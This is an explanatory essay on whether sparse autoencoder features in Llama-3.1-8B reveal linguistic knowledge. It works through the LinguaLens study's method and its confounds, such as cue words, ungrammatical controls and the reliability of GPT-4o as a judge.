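# Sparse autoencoder features as a test of linguistic knowledge in language models

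## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Linguists describe a text by the properties of its sentences, such as a past-tense verb, a simile or a politely worded request. Current models write fluent English with few grammatical errors, so they behave as if they knew the things that linguists describe. But this behavior doesn't establish whether anything inside the models corresponds to those descriptions.

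One recent approach to this question uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to split a model's internal numbers into a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose one such unit, called an SAE feature, is active on sentences with a past-tense verb and inactive on others, and increasing its activation makes the model write more in the past tense. The linguists' category then seems to have a counterpart inside the model. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for counterparts to 145 properties of English and Chinese sentences and concluded that language models do have linguistic knowledge.

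Reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it knows syntax. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that a model with enormous training data could produce grammatical text by recognising shallow statistical patterns, without any deeper grasp of syntax. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", someone who knows the rule matches "are" to "keys" and ignores "cabinet". A system that had met "the keys" followed by "are" often enough would also write "are" without knowing the rule, so this sentence alone can't show which of the two wrote it.

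### Tokens, layers and activations

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These fragments may not match the parts a linguist would divide a word into. In Millière's example, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, which is how the word "keys" can affect the choice of a verb several words later. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list, so it is a running total of what the layers have computed so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these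 scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Jing and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. At one token per word, the five words "The keys to the cabinet" therefore produce 160 activations, or about 655,000 unlabeled numbers.

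Nobody gives a language model grammatical labels during training. The model guesses the next token in real text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that the guess would be slightly less wrong next time. If something like "noun" or "past tense" does turn up in the activations, it presumably got there because it helped with prediction.

### Six levels of language

Linguists divide their subject by what they describe. Kilroe (2019), in a textbook chapter for language teachers, lists the main areas as speech sounds, words, sentences and meaning. Sounds and meaning each have two subfields, making six levels in all.

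| Level | What linguists study there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetics | The physical properties of speech sounds | "Pat spat." Most English speakers release a puff of air after the "p" in "Pat" but not after the one in "spat". |
| Phonology | How a language sorts its sounds and combines them | "Cats chase dogs." The plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and like "z" in "dogs". |
| Morphology | The internal structure of words | "He was able to stabilize the situation." The suffix "-ize" makes a verb out of "stable". |
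| Syntax | How words combine into phrases and sentences | "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun. |
| Semantics | The meaning of words and sentences | "The road flooded because the river rose." The word "because" presents one event as the cause of the other. |
| Pragmatics | How context and intention shape meaning | "Would you please sit down?" The form is a question; the speaker is making a request. |

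Phonetics and phonology are easy to confuse. In the University of Vermont's *Useful Vocabulary*, phonetics covers how the vocal tract makes sounds and their acoustics, while phonology covers how speakers perceive and categorise them. Both are awkward to apply to a model that handles only text. For example, "cats" and "dogs" end in the same letter, and the model never receives the difference in sound. Anything it has learned about pronunciation must come from spelling, rhymes, or people writing about pronunciation.

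A linguistic phenomenon is a property that linguists describe at any of these levels. Many phenomena belong to more than one level. The English past tense is morphological because it changes the form of the verb, and semantic because it places an event in time, so Jing and colleagues tag it as both. They tag the passive voice as both syntax and semantics. A finding that "syntax" is located in one part of a model and "semantics" in another therefore depends partly on how researchers classified the borderline cases.

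### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The obvious place to look for a past-tense detector is a single neuron, a unit in a layer's MLP that computes one number per token. If one neuron had a high value on past-tense verbs and nowhere else, we would need no other tool to find the detector.

Neurons in language models mostly do not respond to just one kind of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A high value on that neuron therefore doesn't show whether the model is processing a citation or a sentence in Korean. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

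The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more things than it has neurons, so it represents each one with its own combination of neurons, a direction in the space of activations, and these combinations overlap. With only two neurons, for example, it could use three directions 120 degrees apart, and at least one neuron would then be part of all three. This works as long as few of the things a model represents occur together. Sparse autoencoders are based on this explanation and try to recover the directions.

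Superposition is a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of this research, it remains a hypothesis in large language models, and finding such neurons does not show that it is the cause. Bricken and colleagues worked out an example in which a neuron has two meanings without any superposition. Imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. The average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favors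 the neuron with two meanings.

A neuron that fires for both the bank that lends money and the bank of a river looks polysemantic on the standard measures. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests that such a neuron registers the word form "bank" before the model has determined which sense applies. Most of the shared neurons in that study did not distinguish between senses, and only a small remainder looked like real superposition. A linguist might consider a neuron that responds to a word form coherent, since word forms are among the things linguists describe.

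Neurons may also be better units of analysis than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb form, kept the top-ranked ones, replaced the values of the rest with averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right form remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and roughly as many SAE features were needed to do the same. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

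This result weakens the case for sparse autoencoders but doesn't remove it. The two hundred neurons that jointly control agreement are few, but the result doesn't show that any one of them represents only agreement. The test also covered only one phenomenon, in sentences built from templates. Someone looking for a single unit that represents simile, for example, still has a reason to look beyond neurons, though a weaker one than the field assumed in 2023.

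### Earlier ways of asking

Researchers were using neural networks to study linguists' questions well before sparse autoencoders, and Millière's chapter covers most of that history. The first approach adapted the linguist's acceptability judgement. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities that an older type of network gave to the singular and plural forms of a verb. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, the network did much worse than chance. Three years later a transformer, the design behind today's models, was close to perfect on the same task. BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, extended the idea to 67 types of English sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs each. A model passes an item such as "Many girls insulted themselves/herself" if it gives the acceptable version the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, against an estimated 88.6%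 for people. Researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to identify a property such as part of speech from a model's activations, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses that property. Others studied attention directly and found components that link verbs to their objects or pronouns to the nouns they stand for. In interventions, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a network's activations in cases where it had got agreement wrong, and its accuracy improved. By 2024 Marks and colleagues had applied sparse autoencoders to agreement and found that fewer than 100 components accounted for much of a small model's agreement behaviour.

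*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models. Among the probing studies, 85% recovered syntactic information from the activations, and 79% of the studies of internal mechanisms reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Publication bias probably explains some of these positive results, as the reviewers acknowledge. Only 19% of the work involved any intervention, and 69% of the articles dealt with English alone. Phenomena on the border between syntax and meaning, such as negation or what a pronoun refers to, had received little attention, and models do worse on them.

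### The study by Jing and colleagues

Jing and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Peking University, tried to fill this gap. They argued that earlier work covered only one or a few phenomena at a time, usually from a single subfield, and that even neurons are too coarse a unit because they respond to several unrelated things. Their method has two parts. For each phenomenon, they prepared 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that do not, ran them all through the model, and searched each layer for SAE features that separate the two sets. Then, for a few phenomena, they changed the value of an SAE feature while the model was writing and had another language model judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent. They summarized the results of each part with a confidence score.

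The study exists in two versions, both on Llama-3.1-8B. The first, from February 2025, was called SAELing and covered 18 phenomena at all six levels of language. The second, from September 2025, is LinguaLens, which Jing and colleagues published that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. It covers 145 phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, at four levels: morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Jing and colleagues do not discuss the omission of phonetics and phonology in the published paper, but the most likely reason is that a text-only model does not process sound. Evidence for those two levels has to come from the first version or from other people's work.

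The increase from 18 to 145 is real, but the larger number slightly overstates the variety. The English and Chinese lists overlap, so passive voice, politeness, euphemism and a number of others count twice, once per language. Some English entries are also closely related, such as those for the past tense, irregular past-tense forms and reference to past time. A fine-grained list is useful for seeing which distinctions a model draws, but 145 successes would not be 145 independent pieces of evidence.

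In their abstract, Jing and colleagues make the ambitious claim that they have "strong evidence that LLMs possess genuine linguistic knowledge", where LLMs are large language models. Their conclusion is worded slightly more carefully, saying that models "inherently encode structured linguistic knowledge". A model could encode simile, in the sense that some SAE feature reliably activates when one appears, without using that information when it writes. The feature might even be responding to the word "like". Genuine knowledge seems to require more than encoding, and the abstract's claim is the one that needs testing. The plural "LLMs" is also a stretch, since every experiment used the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Jing and colleagues attribute to limited computing power.

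## How a sparse autoencoder yields candidate linguistic features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only to reconstruct a language model's activations accurately while keeping few of its own units active. Training uses no grammatical information, so a unit that tracks the past tense is a by-product, and researchers have to search for it afterwards. Jing and colleagues searched an existing set of SAEs.

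### From activation to features and back

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every SAE feature a score. Let h be an activation, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The encoder multiplies h by a table of learned weights W, with one row per feature, and adds a list of learned offsets b:

s = Wh + b

A feature's score is high when the activation points in roughly the same direction as that feature's row of weights. A sparsity rule then replaces most of the scores with zero, which leaves the feature values f:

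f = rule(s)

The decoder has its own table D, with one column per feature. It multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's value, adds the results together, and adds another list of offsets c. The rebuilt activation is

ĥ = Df + c

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save its activations, and adjust W, b, D and c to reduce the reconstruction loss:

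loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't change the language model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens of text.

If every feature could be active at once, an SAE with more features than there are numbers in h could get a low loss just by copying h. When only a few features can be active for each token, the SAE can keep the loss low only if its features match patterns that recur across many activations. Researchers hope that a person would recognise some of these patterns.

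Each feature has two directions, the encoder row that detects it and the decoder column that adds it back. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an early design that forced the two to be identical, but later designs usually let them differ. Jing and colleagues define their "base vectors" as rows of the encoder, which affects how to read their results. Finding the sentences that activate a feature tests its encoder row, whereas changing its value and checking what the model writes tests its decoder column. A feature could do well on one test and badly on the other.

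### Keeping only a few features active

Cunningham and colleagues set negative scores to zero and added a penalty to the loss that grew with the sum of the feature values. The penalty makes most features inactive, but it also shrinks the values of features that should be strongly active, because smaller values reduce the penalty. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The researcher chooses k directly, and the loss needs no such penalty.

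With TopK, a feature outside the top k contributes nothing to the rebuilt activation, so training does not adjust it and it may never become active again. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens, and without precautions up to 90% of their features died. One remedy is to periodically build an extra reconstruction from dead features alone and add its error to the loss. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses this remedy. When Gao and colleagues combined it with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% of the features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE.

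Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed a different rule, JumpReLU. Each feature gets its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(s) = s if s is above θ, and 0 otherwise

The number of active features can now vary from token to token, and the loss includes a fixed charge λ for each one:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The thresholds are hard to train because a small change to one usually has no effect on the loss for a single activation, but the loss jumps when a score crosses the threshold. Over many activations, though, some scores always lie close to the threshold, and these indicate whether raising it would increase the reconstruction error by more than it would reduce the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used these scores to train the thresholds. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*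 (2026), two SAEs for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B have thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.36.

JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK did with the same number of active features, and people found randomly chosen features from both about equally easy to interpret. For a search like Jing and colleagues', the choice between the two probably matters less than the total number of features and the value of k.

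### A toy SAE with three features

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three features, for past tense, plural and simile. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for past tense, (−0.5, 0.87) for plural and (−0.5, −0.87) for simile. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder rows equal the decoder columns and all offsets be zero. TopK keeps one feature (k = 1), and JumpReLU has a threshold of 0.5.

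| Token | Activation | Scores for past tense, plural, simile | TopK keeps | JumpReLU keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | (1.9, 0.2) | 1.9, −0.8, −1.1 | past tense, 1.9 | past tense, 1.9 |
| table | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 | past tense, 0.3 | nothing |
| were | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | past tense, 1.5 | past tense, 1.5 |

For "walked", the past-tense score is 1 × 1.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.9. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0), which differs from the original (1.9, 0.2) by 0.2 in the second coordinate. An SAE handles this case well, with a loss of 0.04.

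"Table" has nothing to do with tense, but TopK must keep one feature, and the past-tense feature scores highest, so it comes out slightly active. JumpReLU leaves it off. In a real SAE with k = 128, some of the 128 places may likewise go to features that scored only slightly higher than the rest, which is one reason to be careful about small activation values.

The word "were" is both past and plural. Suppose the language model built its activation from two parts past tense and one part plural, 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87), or (1.5, 0.87). The past-tense direction points partly away from the plural direction, so the past-tense part cancels the plural part's contribution, leaving a plural score of zero. Under both rules, only the past-tense feature is active, and the rebuilt activation, (1.5, 0), loses a quarter of the original's squared length. A trained encoder can learn weights that reduce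 this interference, and an activation with 4,096 numbers has far more room for separate directions than one with two. Even so, an SAE can fail to list a phenomenon that is present in the activation.

### The SAEs in the central study

Jing and colleagues used OpenSAE, a set of SAEs that Tsinghua University's THU-KEG group trained and released, with one SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They set k to 128. Each SAE almost certainly has 262,144 features, or 64 times the length of an activation. Some feature numbers in the study run above 259,000, and THU-KEG's download page for one of the SAEs, *OpenSAE-LLaMA-3.1-Layer_13*, lists two weight files of 4.29 and 4.3 gigabytes. Those sizes match an encoder and a decoder that each store 4,096 weights for each of 262,144 features, at four bytes per weight.

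At that size, the 32 SAEs together have about 8.4 million features and roughly 69 billion weights, more than eight times as many weights as the language model itself. Each token activates at most 1 in 2,048 of the features.

Most other recent SAEs are narrower. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set for the same language model, offers 32,000 or 128,000 features per SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set for Alibaba's Qwen models, keeps 50 or 100 features active and is 16 to 64 times as wide as the activations. Gao and colleagues found that with a higher k, the number of active features, single features were harder to explain by the tokens they respond to but, up to a point, better at predicting a known property of a text. So a k of 128 may help someone who already has a category in mind, as Jing and colleagues did, though each feature may be harder to describe cleanly.

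Even so, 128 active features per token is more than the number of grammatical and stylistic facts anyone would list about the word "like" in a sentence about someone's eyes. Many of these features presumably concern the topic, the word itself or the kind of document, so researchers have to pick out the linguistic ones. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the main difficulty in the field has moved from learning features to finding the interesting ones.

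### SAELing: counting sentences

In SAELing, the first version of the study, the search began with sentences that contain the phenomenon, such as a set of similes. Ranking features by their total activation over all the sentences works badly, because weak activation on every token can add up to more than strong activation on one. A feature that responds only to the "like" of a simile might add about 3.3 per sentence, while a feature that sits at 0.5 on every token of a ten-word sentence adds 5 and may have nothing to do with similes.

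Jing and colleagues instead ranked features by the share of sentences on which they were active, so one strong response to "like" counted as much as a response to every word. This ranking gives a perfect score to features that are active on all text, so they also removed these background features, 42 of them at layer 26. Such features are a known by-product of SAE training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that in SAEs with about 131,000 features, fewer than about 80 (0.06%) were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and that these were harder to interpret than the rest.

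Jing and colleagues tested both rankings at layer 26 on a simile feature they already knew, number 75327. It ranked 1,135th by summed activation but 13th by share of sentences with the background features removed. A person can read through 13 candidates, but 1,135 is too many to be practical. Because the test covers only one known feature, it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

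Sentences that contain similes also tend to be descriptive and to mention eyes, stars and weather, so features for these things will have a high share too. Jing and colleagues dealt with this by adding one or two counterfactual sentences, which resemble the others but lack the phenomenon, and keeping only the features that were inactive on them. The feature they wanted typically ranked in the top five. The method is simple and sensible, but one or two sentences can rule out only the unrelated features that happen to be active on them.

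In SAELing, many features were active in only one language. Jing and colleagues considered this undesirable, so they assembled a set with equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences to find features that work in both. This search favours shared features, so finding some is no evidence that most features are shared.

Jing and colleagues also disregarded activations below a fifth of a feature's maximum when they calculated how necessary a phenomenon was to the feature. The simile feature has a value of 3.288 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky", and 0.557 in "He looks like his father", which is below the cutoff and so counts as inactive. They interpret the weak response to the literal comparison as a by-product of the model's processing that fades in later layers. One would also expect a weak response if the feature responds partly to the word "like", and the cutoff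 removes that evidence from the score.

In another of their examples, a feature for intransitive verbs (verbs without an object) also activates on a verb with an object. Its activation is 1.368 on "traveled" and 0.362, more than a quarter as much, on "drove" in "She drove the car to the supermarket". The rule would discard the lower value only if the feature's maximum on other sentences was above 1.81.

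### LinguaLens: ranking pairs

LinguaLens, the second version, used all 50 sentence pairs for each phenomenon instead of the one or two added counterfactuals. For each SAE feature, Jing and colleagues subtracted its activation on the counterfactual from its activation on the original sentence and averaged the difference over the 50 pairs. They kept the features whose average difference, ignoring its sign, was above the 75th percentile.

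The 75th-percentile filter probably removes only the features that showed no difference between the two sets of sentences. A ten-token sentence can have at most 1,280 active feature values, so a hundred such sentences can have at most 128,000. A great many of those must be repeats, because the two sentences of a pair share most of their words. A quarter of the 262,144 features is 65,536, and probably far fewer than that respond differently to the two sets, which would make the 75th percentile zero.

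Most of the selection therefore happens in the next step. Jing and colleagues ranked the remaining features by Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), which is high when a feature tends to switch on when the phenomenon is added and off when it is removed. They gave the activation patterns of the ten highest-ranking features to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which decided whether each feature really tracked the phenomenon. They repeated this for each of 145 phenomena in each of 32 layers, a total of 4,640 searches and up to 46,400 candidates, which explains why they wanted a model to judge them.

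### How good a judge GPT-4o is

To check GPT-4o's verdicts, Jing and colleagues compared them with those of three linguists on 290 candidates. GPT-4o and the linguists accepted the same 120 candidates, rejected the same 159, and disagreed on 11. They agreed on 96% of the candidates, compared with about 51% expected by chance given how many each side accepted and rejected. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is about 0.92.

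GPT-4o, the study's own judge, accepted between 120 and 131 of the 290 candidates (41 to 45%). If the sample is typical, more than half of the features that rank in the top ten by FRC don't track the phenomenon in question, according to GPT-4o. A high FRC rank is a reason to examine a feature, but much of the selection depends on GPT-4o's later judgment.

The prompt told GPT-4o which phenomenon to look for, which made its task easier but also made false positives more likely. If a feature is active on the word "because" in 50 sentences, a judge asked whether it tracks causality could reasonably say yes. Asked what the feature responds to, with no hint, the same judge might say "the word 'because'". The linguists' agreement doesn't rule out this error, because someone looking for causality in the same evidence can make the same mistake.

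Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" still did well on a common automatic score, because it covered everything that activated the unit and the score gave little weight to the many uses of "stop" that didn't.

Cunningham and colleagues had already used a stricter procedure. They showed a language model text on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature, without suggesting an answer. The model then used that description to predict the feature's activation on other text, and the description was scored by how well the predictions matched the actual activation. Good descriptions were hard to produce. The first five features in one of their SAEs scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring description involved the number 5. A similar test of LinguaLens would show whether "simile"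 predicts a feature's activation on ordinary text, beyond the 100 sentences used to find the feature.

### What the search cannot find

An SAE doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out can't appear among the candidates. As an example of the accuracy researchers accept, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which also uses Llama-3.1-8B, keeps SAEs for its main experiments if they account for more than 85% of the variance in the activations at layer 19, so just under 15% can be missing.

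An SAE with a high percentage score can still lose information that matters for the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this loss in performance with the loss from setting the activations to zero. Jing and colleagues' SAEs have far fewer features, though their language model is also much smaller. If the search finds no feature for some phenomenon, the model may lack one, or the SAE may have missed it.

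The search can also miss a phenomenon that several features share. It scores each SAE feature separately, so it works best when one feature covers the whole phenomenon. Cunningham and colleagues found three features for the apostrophe in a small model. One was active before the "s" of words like "let's", another in "I'll" and "we'll", and the third in "don't" and "won't". A search for contractions in general would rank all three low, because each misses most of the examples. But the division is reasonable, and arguably fits the grammar better than a single "apostrophe" category, since "'ll" marks the future and "n't" marks negation.

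Wide SAEs are more likely to split a linguistic phenomenon among several features, because features become more specific as their number grows. Jing and colleagues suggest that linguistic phenomena are spread over several features in various layers, and at layer 26 they found four features closely related to simile and four to politeness. Their search can find several partial matches for a phenomenon, but it doesn't test whether the matches together cover it. If a phenomenon were split among 30 features, each active on a different 3% of the examples, every feature would score low.

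## Building the sentence sets: minimal contrast pairs and counterfactual sentences

Past-tense sentences also share other properties, such as having a subject and ending in a full stop, and a feature for any of these properties would be active on every sentence in the set. To find a past-tense feature, researchers therefore also need control sentences that differ only in tense.

### Two kinds of control sentence

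Jing and colleagues wrote two kinds of control. In a minimal contrast pair, they changed only the part that carries the phenomenon, even if the result was ungrammatical, as in "The book on the shelf is…" and "The book on the shelf are…". A language model reads from left to right, so its activations for the two sentences can differ only from the verb onward.

A counterfactual sentence has to be grammatical. For the genitive, the construction that links a thing to its owner or to the whole it belongs to, SAELing pairs "The roof of the house…" with "She is afraid of spiders". Both contain "of", but in the second it goes with "afraid" and doesn't link a part to a whole. A feature that responds to every "of" is active on both, so the search can discard it.

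Some phenomena have no minimal pair. In "Time is a thief", for instance, the metaphor doesn't come from any single word, and removing "thief" leaves an incomplete sentence.

### Writing the sentences

For SAELing, Jing and colleagues wrote 5 to 10 examples of each phenomenon by hand. They used OpenAI's o1 to expand these to about 80 sentences with the phenomenon and 80 counterfactuals, then reviewed the results manually. The 18 phenomena have about 2,900 sentences in total. o1 likely imitated the examples it was given, so the sets probably have less variety than you would expect from their size.

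LinguaLens has about 7,250 pairs. Writers had to change only the smallest unit that carries the phenomenon and to preserve the meaning, so that the edited sentence would be true in the same circumstances as the original. Reviewers then checked one another's work.

It is hard to keep an edit minimal and also preserve the sentence's meaning. Jing and colleagues suggest replacing "is eaten" with "eats" as a minimal edit that removes the passive voice. But this would turn "The mouse is eaten by the cat" into "The mouse eats by the cat", which makes the mouse the eater. Preserving the meaning also requires swapping the cat and the mouse, so the edit is no longer minimal. For some other phenomena on the list, such as negating prefixes and the past tense, any edit changes the meaning. Taking "un-" off "unhappy" reverses what the sentence claims, and removing the past tense changes when the event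 happened.

A control sentence can be useful without meaning the same thing as the sentence it is compared with. But each set is still a compromise, and whether it does any harm depends on which other differences it introduces.

### When one word carries the whole difference

Jing and colleagues illustrate LinguaLens with the pair "Her eyes shine like stars" and "Her eyes shine". Suppose all 50 simile pairs worked this way. A feature that responds to the word "like", whatever its role in the sentence, would be active on all 50 similes and none of the 50 controls. On any measure that only compares the two groups, it would get the same perfect score as a feature that detects similes.

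Two more kinds of sentence would separate them:

| Sentence | Simile? | Contains "like"? | Simile feature | Detector of "like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her eyes shine like stars. | yes | yes | active | active |
| Her eyes shine. | no | no | inactive | inactive |
| He looks like his father. | no | yes | inactive | active |
| Her hands were as cold as ice. | yes | no | active | inactive |

If half of the 50 controls resembled "He looks like his father", a feature that only detected the word "like" would be wrong on 25 of them. The simile feature from SAELing responded only weakly to that sentence, so it probably detects more than the word. One sentence is weak evidence, though, and similes with "as" would show whether the feature also responds to similes without "like".

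A cue word is a confound only for some phenomena. LinguaLens defines existential quantifiers as words like "some" and "any", so a feature that responds to those words is close to what the linguist had in mind. Cue words are a problem for phenomena such as simile, causality and politeness, where the usual word and the phenomenon can each occur without the other.

A search for reasoning features gives good evidence that this happens in practice. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared text in which a model reasons step by step with text in which it doesn't, and picked the 100 SAE features that best separated the two. They then took a few of the words that most activated each feature (three, for example) and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated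 between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote text without reasoning that still activated them, and paraphrases of the reasoning that kept its meaning but didn't activate them. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect SAEs to favour cue words. In their simplified model, an activation has a constant part, which is one direction for a recurring cue, and a varied part of strength b, spread evenly over m directions. An SAE with a sparsity penalty λ removes small components and keeps large ones. The share of the varied part's squared length that survives is, on average, at most

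√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b

With λ equal to b, the limit is about 48% when the varied part is spread over 4 directions, and less than 0.0001% when it is spread over 100. The cue survives much more easily because it sits in a single direction. In a simile, the word "like" would be the constant part, and the things compared would be the varied part. Ma and colleagues describe the model as idealised and use it only to motivate their experiments. They prove a similar result for TopK, the rule that Jing and colleagues use in their SAEs.

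### When one half of the pair is ungrammatical

LinguaLens illustrates the plural with the pair "I like these books" and "I like these book". Removing the plural ending also makes the sentence ungrammatical. A published counterfactual, "Have you seen blue notebook anywhere?", has a similar problem because it lacks a word such as "my" before "blue". If most pairs for a phenomenon are like this, a feature that is active on grammatical text and inactive on ungrammatical text would distinguish the sentences in each pair, even if it had no connection to plurals or possession.

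Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for SAE features that were more active on the unacceptable sentences in BLiMP than on the acceptable ones. They found candidate features in six models and set those features to zero. This made the unacceptable sentences more probable, as expected if the features detect errors, but it usually changed the probability of the acceptable sentences too. They interpret many of these features as encoding general fluency. The LinguaLens search favours features that are active on the intact sentence, so the confound there would be a feature that is more active on fluent sentences in general.

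Four sentences would separate plural marking from grammatical error: "I like these books", "I like this book", "I like these book" and "I like this books". A feature for the plural ending should be active on the two sentences with "books", including the ungrammatical one. A feature for well-formed text should be active on the two correct sentences. "I like this book" differs from the original by two words, which is a drawback under the minimal-edit rule, but it's the better control.

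### Differences that recur across pairs

An unintended difference between the two sentences of a pair is a problem mainly when it recurs across many pairs. The genitive example from SAELing breaks the rule about small edits, since it replaces the roof and the house with a woman and spiders. A feature that responds to buildings would separate that pair, but it would not separate the other 79 if they are about other things.

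In one set of the released sentences, *LinguaLens Data*, the writers removed active verbs by turning each sentence into the passive, so that "They teach art classes to adults on weekends" became "Art classes are taught to adults on weekends by them". In five consecutive pairs from this set, every active sentence begins with a pronoun, and every passive one ends in "by" and a pronoun and is exactly two words longer. A feature that responds to a pronoun at the start of a sentence would separate all five pairs. One of the active sentences, "He found a coin that was buried in the backyard", also contains a passive, "was buried".

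Pairs for the agentive suffix, the ending that turns "piano" into "pianist", have a similar problem. One pair replaces "The pianist played a beautiful classical piece" with "The piano played a beautiful classical piece", which also swaps a person for an object. If many pairs do this, a feature that responds to people would look like a feature for the suffix. Sentences about a chef or a pilot, whose job titles lack the suffix, would show which of the two the feature responds to.

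### A check against other constructions

Jing and colleagues tested some of these alternatives in LinguaLens. They ran the SAE features selected by the search on 80 sentences with the target phenomenon and on 80 sentences for each of several control constructions (sentence patterns other than the target). The features were active on 74 to 80 of the target sentences and on none of the controls. With no activations in 80 sentences of a given kind, the true activation rate for that kind is probably below 4%.

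This result rules out features that are active on all text and features that respond to common sentence properties, such as having a subject or a final full stop. If the control sentences are grammatical, it also rules out features for general well-formedness, which would have been active on them. So the check removes much of the problem that ungrammatical sentences in the pairs could cause, at least for the features it was applied to.

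Controls that lack a construction's cue word give little evidence about whether a feature responds to the construction or only to the word. A feature that responds to "because" would be active on all 80 causal sentences and on none of 80 relative clauses without the word, so the controls would have to contain the cue. "She is afraid of spiders" contains "of" but is not a genitive, so the supposedly faulty pair that uses it is a stronger test of the genitive than a pair with "of" removed.

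### How BLiMP differs

BLiMP is a benchmark on which language models choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence. One of its pairs is "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). Both are questions, but only the second breaks a rule. If researchers subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, whatever the model computes about questions in general would largely cancel out, leaving whatever responds to the violation. BLiMP pairs are therefore suited to testing whether a model has something that tracks a rule, while LinguaLens pairs are suited to testing for something that tracks a construction.

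BLiMP is nevertheless stricter in ways that the LinguaLens sets could copy. Warstadt and colleagues generated its sentences from templates written by linguists, filling the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, each labelled with its grammatical properties. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. In the question about John's bikes, they contain the same words in a different order, so no detector of a single word could separate them.

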